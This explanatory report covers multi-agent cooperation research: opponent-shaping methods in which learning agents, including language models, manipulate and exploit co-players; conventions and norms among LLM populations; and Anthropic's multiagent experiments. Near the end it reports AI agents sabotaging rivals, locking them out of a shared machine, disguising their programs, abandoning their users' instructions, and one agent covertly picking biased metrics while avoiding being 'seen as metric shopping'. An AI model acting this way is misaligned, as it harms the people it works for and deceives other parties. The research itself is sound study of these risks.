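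Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the chip game's payoffs minus 3. Each agent learned five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives average payoffs per round with the 3 points added back, and A's payoff comes first:

| | B is a naive learner | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A is a naive learner** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
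| **A uses LOLA** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

Each agent does better with LOLA, whatever the other uses. A firm could therefore adopt it without waiting for its rival. By contrast, a firm that made its agent give weight to the rival's payoff lost out if it did so alone. In matching pennies, pairs of LOLA agents settled close to the equilibrium instead of circling.

One worry is an arms race, in which agents start to account for their opponents' attempts to anticipate them. Foerster and colleagues tested an agent that assumed its opponent used LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, it scored 1.83, less than the 1.96 it would have scored by using LOLA itself. They expected that opponents that search more widely might find ways to exploit LOLA, but they did not test this.

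LOLA also needs information that a rival would keep private. To calculate the extra term, A must know B's payoffs, and either know B's parameters or estimate them from B's behaviour. Estimating them worked less well in the Coin Game, where an agent gets a point for any coin it picks up but loses 2 points whenever the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins of both colours without preference. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them.

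The method is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents interact, because each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

### Longer games and adjusted advantages

LOLA looks only a step or so ahead, but changing another agent's behaviour may take many updates. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) therefore treats the whole learning process as a longer game, in which each of the shaper's moves is a strategy for the next ordinary game. The payoff is the result of that game, after which the other agents update and the shaper moves again. Standard trial-and-error learning can then find a good way to shape opponents without calculating how their updates depend on the shaper's parameters. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies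 this method and defines shaping as acting to "manipulate" a co-player's learning.

Whether the manipulation benefits the co-player depends on how the co-player learns. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), agents that train with the longer game against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while two such agents that train to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

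*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) takes a simpler route by changing one number in an ordinary learning algorithm. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result from the same situation. Learning algorithms make actions with a positive advantage more likely. For two agents, the method replaces A's advantage at time t with:

A's advantage now + βγ × S × (B's advantage now)

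S is the sum of A's past advantages, with older ones counting less. The weight β sets how strongly A tries to shape B, and γ is how much the next round counts relative to the current one. If things have recently gone better than A expected, S is positive and A learns to favour actions that help B; if worse, S is negative and A learns to favour actions that hurt B. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the method produces behaviour close to tit-for-tat.

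The product βγS works like the weight w in a prosocial reward. Leaving aside effects on later orders, A therefore learns to order honestly when βγS is above one half. Unlike a prosocial weight, which is fixed, βγS falls when a rival takes advantage of it, and can turn into spite.

There is also evidence that Advantage Alignment works with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated economy in which five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and three investors decide which companies to fund. In the original simulation, even investors that cared almost only about companies' environmental and social scores did not change the outcome, so there was hardly a dilemma to solve. Duque and colleagues created one by multiplying the effect of climate spending by 70.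 The companies and investors trained with Advantage Alignment then reached the highest total wealth of the methods compared, but the result for climate policy depends heavily on that adjustment.

### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced how selfish attempts at manipulation end in cooperation. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each payoff was 1 lower than in the chip game.

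The first setup paired one shaper with one naive learner. The shaper learned extortion, which means rewarding the other agent just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping most of the gain. In the chip example, A can do this by setting r to 0.6. B then gets 1 by always padding and 1.2 by always ordering honestly, so it learns to be honest. A gets 2.4, more than the 2 it would get from mutual honesty. A shaper that started out always defecting also learned to extort, because extortion gave it a higher payoff than mutual defection.

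Meulemans and colleagues then let two extorting agents learn from playing each other, and both became cooperative. The chip example suggests why. If both agents have an r of 0.6, A loses 1 point by sending an honest order but has a 60% chance of getting one in return, which is worth 2 points. As long as the next order matters nearly as much as this one, A does better by answering honesty with honesty more often, and so does B. Both values of r therefore rise towards 1, which is tit-for-tat.

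Cooperation among the shapers depended on having naive learners in the group to exploit. Groups made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection if they started there, because no shaper had a chance to see that a different strategy could change what others learned. Adding naive learners gave the shapers a reason to switch from mutual defection to extortion, and playing against each other then led them from extortion to cooperation.

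This account also explains why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead but did badly against each other when they looked 20 ahead. A LOLA agent simulates its opponent as a naive learner that starts with the opponent's real parameters. After a few simulated updates, this learner still behaves much like the real opponent, which is also trying to extort. After 20, it has become easy to extort, so both agents learn to extort a learner that is unlike their real opponent.

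Meulemans and colleagues also developed a learning rule that needs no access to other agents' parameters. Its agents remember many games in a row, so they can observe how others change. The rule takes into account that naive learners usually update after a whole batch of games, so any single action has little effect on their learning. Agents with the same kind of network ended up defecting when trained with the older rule from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*.

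The researchers tested the new rule on a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents could also briefly freeze each other. The shapers got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, while pairs of shapers divided it more fairly. The naive partners still earned more with these shapers than with agents trained by the other methods.

### Learning within a single game

These methods divide agents into naive learners that update often and shapers that update slowly. Weis and colleagues showed that one agent can be both. Their small networks could use the whole history of a game to adjust to an opponent without changing their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Training then changed the parameters between games.

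Each agent played half of its 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against another learning agent. In the other half, its opponent followed a fixed strategy of five probabilities of cooperating, like those in the LOLA experiment but chosen at random. Nobody told the agent which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to work this out from the opponent's moves.

One of the two learning algorithms was standard, and the other predicted how the game would continue and favoured moves with better predicted results. With either algorithm, agents learned to cooperate with each other only if their training included the fixed strategies. Even then, they defected against each other if they were told at the start of each game whom they faced. They received either a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learner. They no longer needed to adapt during the game, so other agents could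 not shape how they adapted.

To check this explanation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

- An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good reply to each one within a game.
- They froze that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of the way it adapted.
- They then trained two extorting agents against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation.

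The last stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm. Its agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random start. The main experiment, which used a mixture of opponents, did not have this problem.

The result matters for language models because they also adapt to what they read during a conversation, and developers train them on text from many sources. Weis and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary training with varied partners could produce cooperative agents at scale. But every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, and perfectly rational agents that knew this would defect from the start. Weis and colleagues judged that networks this small would behave as if the game had no fixed end. More capable agents may not behave this way, and Zhu and colleagues found that most reasoning models did not.

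The other reason is that a reputation system works by identifying agents to one another, and in this experiment knowing the opponent's identity destroyed cooperation. The comparison is imperfect, because the agents learned a fixed opponent's entire strategy and not just its name or record. Still, combining the two approaches may not give the benefits of both.

### Language models that shape each other

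*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applies the longer-game approach to language models. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. They played games of 20 rounds, answering with a single letter for "cooperate" or "defect". The naive learner updated after each game, while the shaper updated only after five games and could see a running count of past outcomes.

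In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two naive learners ended up with 1 each. When a shaper trained with a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.10. In repeat tests against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, the shapers averaged 3.97. Giving one naive learner a count of the current game's outcomes did not help it exploit the other, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone.

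This is worse for the victim than extortion, because an extorted agent gains at least a little by cooperating, but these learners could have got a payoff of 1 by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then cut back further, and the partner's learning did not keep up. In matching pennies, where an agent can guarantee itself an average of zero by choosing at random, the shaper still won nearly every round.

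The same method helped both sides in a Stag Hunt. Pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare in 90% of runs and averaged a payoff of 1.30 each. With a shaper, every run ended with both agents hunting stag, and each averaged 3.96, close to the maximum of 4. The shaper was equally selfish in both games, but in the Stag Hunt it could get its own highest payoff only if its partner got the same.

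Developers could also use shaping to make language models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to try to train models that cooperate but are hard to exploit. The paper uses this method because it had worked in complex games and needed little enough compute to run on large models.

### Discovering a learning rule

Researchers designed LOLA and Advantage Alignment by hand. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used a neural network to discover a rule for updating an agent's strategy, a method they call DUOS. After training, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and observations from play, so it needs none of the private information that LOLA requires.

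Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a prisoner's dilemma over 50 matches of 20 rounds. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. By the end, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. When the researchers froze the DUOS agent's strategy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on the DUOS agent continuing to change its strategy.

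Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% near the end. This looks like the pattern that Meulemans and colleagues found, but the training favored cooperation. When DUOS agents trained against copies of themselves, each received the average of both agents' payoffs, and such a team reward can produce cooperation without any shaping. The exploitation result is stronger evidence of shaping, because the DUOS agent was rewarded only for its own payoff when it trained against naive learners.

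In a tournament against other learning methods, DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. In chicken, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Shapers from two earlier methods always drove straight on, and DUOS did not give way to them, so most of those games ended in crashes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the earlier shapers had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. In the Coin Game, the rule that DUOS discovered was almost identical to ordinary learning and did no shaping.

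### Could this happen to deployed agents?

Opponent shaping is best understood as a way to gain influence, which agents use to cooperate only when cooperation serves them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a shaper usually exploits a naive learner. The learner may end up better off than under mutual defection, as it did with LOLA, or much worse off, as in the language-model experiment. Two shapers can cooperate if neither can exploit the other, but the experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on their training partners.

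A firm's exposure depends first on whether its agent learns from dealing with rivals. A language model with fixed parameters cannot be retrained in the way these shapers exploited. But a firm might regularly retrain its purchasing agent on records of past orders, much as Foerster and colleagues imagined car makers retraining self-driving cars on data from their fleets. A rival could then influence the next version through its own orders, without access to the agent. Even an agent with fixed parameters may adapt during a long negotiation, and the experiment by Weis and colleagues with a frozen agent shows that this can be enough for extortion.

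Firms can help protect an agent by leaving suspicious dealings out of its training data, or by training it against opponents designed to exploit it. Lee and colleagues trained against such opponents in matching pennies and reduced their measure of an opponent's potential gain from 0.376 to 0.144.

Shaping also takes many interactions. The 50 matches in the DUOS experiment add up to 1,000 rounds, which would take two chip buyers more than 83 years at one order a month. Agents that set prices or bid for advertising could complete that many in a day. The results of these small games therefore apply more to fast, repetitive markets than to occasional negotiations. Even for those markets, the games leave out much of what language-model agents can do, since none of the agents in these experiments could make an offer, explain a threat or ask why the other had defected.

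## Can shared norms do the work of shared goals?

Suppose the two washing-machine firms want to swap surplus parts. Each firm's agent sends a lorry to one of two meeting places, the harbour near firm A or the airport near firm B, without knowing where the other lorry is going. The swap is worth 3 to the firm that is nearer and 2 to the other. If the lorries miss each other, both firms get nothing:

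| | Agent B chooses the harbour | Agent B chooses the airport |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A chooses the harbour** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent A chooses the airport** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium, but each firm prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, A picks the harbour 60% of the time and B picks it 40% of the time. A then gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from the harbour and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from the airport, so it has no reason to change, and the same is true of B. The lorries miss each other on 52% of trips, and each firm averages 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by always giving way.

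Suppose both agents watch the same fair coin and go to the harbour on heads and the airport on tails. Each firm averages 2.5. Neither agent gains by breaking this rule, because its lorry would arrive alone. The arrangement is therefore a correlated equilibrium. Firm A still prefers the harbour and firm B the airport, so the agents share only the rule and the expectation that the other will follow it.

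### Conventions, sanctions and norms

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as behaviour that people reproduce because of "the weight of precedent". For example, English speakers answer the phone with "hello", although another word would do as well. We can test whether an agent is following a convention by imagining that we replace every "hello" in its memory with "duck duck duck". If it would then answer the phone that way, it was saying "hello" because of precedent. Skills are not conventions under this definition, because people copy them for their results.

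A convention is enough for the lorries, since following it is in each one's interest, but not for the chip orders, where padding earns a point more even if everybody else is honest. The chip buyers need a norm. Leibo and colleagues define norms in terms of sanctions, meaning anything said or done that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when a society-wide convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. If chip buyers customarily refused favours to any firm that padded, and the firm lost more than 1 point as a result, honest ordering would be the better choice. Unlike the payment in a contract, nobody has to sign up to this penalty, but other firms must be willing to impose it.

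Some norms are explicit, such as laws, and others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on when somebody has broken an implicit norm, but they cannot state it as a precise rule. A supplier could write down a ban on padding more easily than a limit on how hard an agent may bargain.

Conventions that need everyone to play a part are fragile in large groups. If each of 100 agents independently does its part 99% of the time, all of them do so only 37% of the time. A single agent can disrupt a convention but cannot replace it, although a large enough group that switches together can lead the rest to switch too.

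### Living together without agreeing

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use these ideas to propose the appropriateness framework as an alternative to alignment. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single ethics. They see this assumption behind coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

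Leibo and colleagues instead treat disagreement as permanent. They point out that many disputes survive education and reflection, and that cultures differ over whether fair shares should be equal, meet needs or reward effort. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together without sharing values, as long as they follow the legislature's rules and customs. Trying to build one correct set of values into AI could also become coercive, because it would dismiss views that did not fit.

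The framework has four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding.** An AI system needs to know where it is working and for whom. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support.
- **Community customisation.** Communities shape the norms for the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation.** Systems keep learning from approval and disapproval after their release.
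- **Polycentric governance.** Users, developers, platforms and regulators each make some of the decisions.

For the chip buyers, a trade association might set norms for ordering, a regulator might limit what the association could permit, and each firm might still choose its own top price.

Continual adaptation would leave agents open to opponent shaping. Leibo and colleagues consider a related worry, that a powerful system might manipulate or ignore the feedback. They would spread feedback across many independent bodies so that no single one was worth capturing. This aim is sensible, but they neither design nor test such a system in the paper.

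Some readers may feel that the framework argues against a position nobody holds, since rational agents can have any values, and two of them can differ forever without either making a mistake or having to seek agreement. On this reading, coherent extrapolated volition would act only where people's values already fit together. Leibo and colleagues reply that this reading treats values as given, whereas in their theory conventions, norms and institutions shape what people value. People also struggle to tell, from inside their own culture, which of their values others share, so anyone who tried to find the coherent part of human values would risk mistaking local values for universal ones.

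The reply is a good reason to be cautious about building such a system, but it doesn't show that the idea depends on everyone eventually agreeing. Both sides accept that the goals of agents with separate principals may always differ. They disagree about whether a designer can treat those goals as fixed while choosing the rules, as is done in mechanism design.

### Rules that the affected parties could accept

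Sanctions work badly if agents disagree about what deserves punishment. A chip buyer that orders 10% more than it expects to need might call the extra a safety margin, while its rival calls it padding. Leibo and colleagues draw on work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, who model law as a solution to this problem. People are more willing to punish a wrongdoer if they expect others to join in, and an institution that publicly rules on what counts as wrong lets them act together. The institution doesn't have to do the punishing itself. If a trade body ruled that ordering 10% extra was acceptable and 20% was not, the buyers could impose the penalties.

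Contractualism, a tradition in moral philosophy associated with T. M. Scanlon, offers one way to choose the institution's rules. Under it, a rule is acceptable only if no one it affects could reasonably reject it. Contractualist proposals for AI would have agents follow rules that pass a test of this kind, whatever the agents or their principals value.

Firm B could reasonably reject a rule that the lorries always meet at the harbour, because tossing a coin instead would raise its average from 2 to 2.5. B could use any reason Firm A gave for the harbour to argue for the airport. Neither firm could make a similar objection to the coin toss. The test also covers people outside the bargain, such as residents beside the harbour who would have to put up with the lorries. Somebody must still decide who is affected and which objections are reasonable, and that is harder when the firms' positions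 are not symmetrical.

### Learning to punish

Agents can learn to enforce a norm. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learned by trial and error to forage for berries. Some berries were poisonous, but the effects came later, so agents had trouble connecting the illness to the berry. Agents did better when eating these berries was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it. As with the fines in the Harvest game, the penalty came sooner than the damage.

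The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey both taboos, and it improved their results in the middle stages of learning. A likely reason is that a second taboo creates more violations, which gives agents more practice at punishing them. The team published a later version of the work in 2022.

The finding somewhat supports the view that useless rules can help a society enforce useful ones. However, the researchers chose both taboos, so the agents learned to enforce norms without having to work out which were worth having.

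### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without anyone choosing one for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the "naming game", in which randomly paired agents each pick a name, in this case a single letter, from a list. Each agent gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a group.

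Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on one letter with all four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Groups of 200 also reached consensus, at about the same speed after adjusting for group size. All four models are now old.

The letters were equally useful, but agents settled on some much more often than others, even when individual agents had no clear preference at the start. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 56.3% of the time by their third. The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. A developer who tested the model only on first choices would have missed this bias.

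A small group can sometimes overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. These agents had to make up 2% of the population to convert the rest with one model, and 67% with another. Groups built on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) extends these tests to populations of up to 10,000 agents. As populations grow, chance affects the result less, and the number of agents needed to overturn a convention approaches what a simple mathematical model predicts. Someone who wanted to change a convention could therefore estimate how many agents to plant, and a single firm can cheaply run many copies of an agent. Group size can also have less predictable effects. According to City St George's, the London university, *Group size effects and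 collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found no single number of agents at which group behaviour changes. That number depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding.

Agents may conform even when they gain nothing by it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the version of the study published in August 2026 covered ten models, and that the agents had no memory, reward or instruction to agree.

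Most models tended to join the majority. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which reanalyses the study, the probability that an agent picks the more popular option is

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the gap between the two options' shares, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. When 55% of agents favour one option, m is 0.1. If β is 2, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, which tends to widen the majority. If β is 0.5, the agent picks it only 52.5% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink. The group can reach a lasting consensus only if β is above 1.

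For some models, β falls as the group grows. Öz puts the largest group that could agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* suggests that the limit comes from perception. A model recognises a three-to-one majority in a group of any size, but it loses track of a narrow majority when there are many choices to read.

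None of these experiments included a conflict of interest. In the naming game, every letter gave both agents equal rewards, and in the majority experiment nothing was at stake. The results make it plausible that the two firms' agents could settle on a meeting place without outside help. They do not show that the agents would come to use the coin, which splits the benefit evenly, or that a firm would accept a convention that always sent its lorry to the place that was worse for it.

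### When agents disagree about what is fair

The coin looks fair because the lorry game is symmetrical. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, change the payoffs so that it is not. Suppose that meeting at the harbour now gives A 4 and B 1, while meeting at the airport gives each firm 2. Three common principles recommend different rules:

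| Principle | Rule | Average payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Make the total as large as possible** | Always the harbour | 4, 1 |
| **Do the best for the worse-off firm** | Always the airport | 2, 2 |
| **Make the product of the payoffs as large as possible** | Toss a fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

Each principle is impartial, because swapping the firms' names would not change its result. But if A's agent follows the first and B's agent follows the second, A's lorry goes to the harbour, B's goes to the airport and both firms get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. The firms may also find it convenient to believe in different principles, since the first favours A and the second favours B.

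Impartiality still rules out some demands. If one meeting place gave the firms 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial principle would justify choosing the second. It has a lower total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off firm with less.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as would happen if two companies released agents without consulting each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the opponent-shaping method LOLA cooperated, because that game has one obvious way to cooperate. In a repeated version of the unequal lorry game, agents from different training runs learned different meeting places, so they could fail to meet.

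Another experiment tested a version of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative plan and punishes departures from it. Pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, while pairs that followed different principles did much worse. In a coin-collecting game, taking certain coins together gave the highest total but favoured one agent. An agent concerned with equality would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin alone to make up some of the difference. An agent that cared only about the total treated this as cheating and punished it.

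As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. When an agent notices that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits nothing on that list. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principles in common.

This flexibility can be exploited. An agent that accepts either the highest total or an equal split will end up with an equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else. A firm that prefers equal splits therefore has a reason to make its agent inflexible, like the driver in a game of chicken who commits to going straight. If both firms commit their agents to different principles, the agents again fail to cooperate. The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs.

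### Norms that harm the people who follow them

A convention can survive even if everyone would prefer another. Suppose the lorries have always met at an old warehouse, where the swap is worth only 1 to each firm. Both firms would do better if the lorries met at the harbour or the airport, but a firm that sent its lorry there alone would get nothing. The old convention is therefore an equilibrium, and precedent gives each agent a good reason to expect the other at the warehouse.

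Sanctions can make a bad norm even harder to leave, since they can punish the first agent that tries. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared ideas of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* gives gender roles as an example of norms that do not always benefit society, and adds that new norms can be hard to establish. The majority experiments suggest how something similar could happen among AI agents. De Marzo told Öz that groups of individually well-aligned agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states" through conformity alone. But the experiment had no right answer, so it did not test whether agents would follow a clearly wrong majority.

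### What agreement costs

Agents could try talking until they agree about everything relevant. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds on how much communication this takes. In his model, N agents, some of them human, have M objectives, each of which gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents begin with different information and beliefs. They agree on an objective when any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, except with a small probability δ.

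Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communication needs at least a number of bits proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Moving from two agents with one objective to 100 agents with ten objectives multiplies it by 25,000. The agents in the proof are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so smarter agents would not escape the limit. The formula gives only the rate of growth, and some groups will agree much more easily than in the worst case.

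The minimum is higher if messages change agents' beliefs only gradually and the agents first have to reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular standard way. It is then proportional to

M × N² × [Dν + log(1/ε)]

D is the number of possible situations, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. A purchasing agent that can write emails and run code faces an enormous number of situations, so D could be large enough to make full agreement impractical. Nayebi proves that agreement is always possible in his model and gives a procedure for reaching it. But for agents with limited computing power, his upper bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with D.

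He concludes that people should choose a few objectives to agree on and concentrate their checks on the situations that matter most for safety. This fits the case for norms, although his theorems concern agreement about objectives rather than obedience to rules. The coin settles each trip with a single bit, no matter how much else the firms disagree about.

The firms must first agree to use the coin, which in the unequal version of the game requires them to agree on a principle of fairness. In doing so, they might misreport their beliefs to get a better deal, which the agents in Nayebi's model do not do. If the firms chose the rule that gave the highest total, for example, firm A would have a reason to exaggerate its gain from the harbour.

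## How do current AI agents behave when their goals conflict?

The two firms in the lorry example know about their conflict before a lorry leaves, so they can look for a rule. Agents may instead discover a conflict partway through a job, when something keeps undoing their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that examined this situation and was based on behaviour the company had seen in real use.

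### Three agents and one program

Each run used three agents, all copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Each agent had instructions to translate the same Python program into a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program was on a fourth machine that all three could change, and nobody told the agents about one another. Anthropic carried out 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

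No finished program could satisfy all three instructions. The agents could still avoid a fight by stopping and asking people which language they wanted.

With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were only following their own instructions. They began to sabotage their rivals' work and protect their own. Some wrote software that kept shutting down the competing versions, some locked the other agents out of the shared machine, and some disguised their programs as a rival's or as routine maintenance. The attacks grew more aggressive as the conflict went on.

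Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. According to the software vendor Hyrax, 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

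In a successful truce, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many left apologies in the shared project, removed their attack software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done, which led to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that cutting off the others' access might harm real colleagues, but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not by itself make agents better at resolving conflicts, and that it lets them use force sooner.

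Anthropic attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. These two models also coordinated worst in a separate experiment in which up to 80 agents built a computer game together. They proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few, so part of their trouble may be a general weakness at working with others. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Agents translating a single program into different languages could not avoid one another by keeping to separate files.

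The reason Mythos 5 did so well is less clear. The person who shared the research on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, could not tell whether the truces emerged on their own or because Anthropic had trained its models to cooperate. If the training included similar conflicts, the result would be weaker evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

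### A biased contest

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep the version that performed best. In one case, the agent working on Rust proposed the tournament because it expected Rust to win. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents abandoned their instructions and handed over the program.

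The losers may still have been better off agreeing to the contest than continuing to fight. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 if its language survives and 0 otherwise, and that if the fighting never ends, no version works. A fair contest gives each agent a one in three chance. If biased measures raise the Rust agent's chance to 80% and leave the others with 10% each, all three still expect more than the 0 they would get from fighting, so the biased contest counts as cooperation under the test of mutual benefit. The other agents could do better only by noticing the bias and bargaining over the measures.

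The people who gave the instructions had no part in this agreement. An agent that gives up does less damage than one that continues the sabotage, but its user ends up with a program in the wrong language. When agents called a truce and asked for human help, they left the choice of language to the people responsible for it.

### Trading for real people

A disagreement over a price is easier to settle because the two sides can agree on a price in between. In Anthropic's staff market, each employee told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. One employee, for example, asked for an agent that sounded exasperated. Anthropic then turned the answers into instructions for each agent.

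The agents traded in four markets, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*. In two, every employee had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, Anthropic randomly gave each employee either Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Only the deals in one market led to a real exchange of goods, and Anthropic did not disclose which one.

Because the assignment was random, differences in the results are unlikely to reflect differences between the employees. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents made about two more deals each than Haiku agents. Opus sellers also got $2.68 more per item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These amounts are substantial, since the average deal was worth about $22. Enterprise DNA notes that the comparison used 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets.

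Employees with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Participants were broadly satisfied, and some were willing to pay for a similar service, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well the agents represented them. The seller of the folding bicycle, for example, could not see that a stronger agent would have got a higher price. A firm that uses a purchasing agent has the same problem unless it can compare many similar deals.

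### Cooperating with strangers

In both of these experiments, Claude agents dealt only with other Claude agents. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested how agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, analyse the entries from 25 teams. Concordia is simulation software in which agents describe in words what they want to do, and a "game master" built on a language model decides what happens. The contest used five kinds of scenario:

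- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and Stag Hunt.
- In Pub Coordination, friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each can earn money by continuing to work.
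- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping the support of their own villagers.

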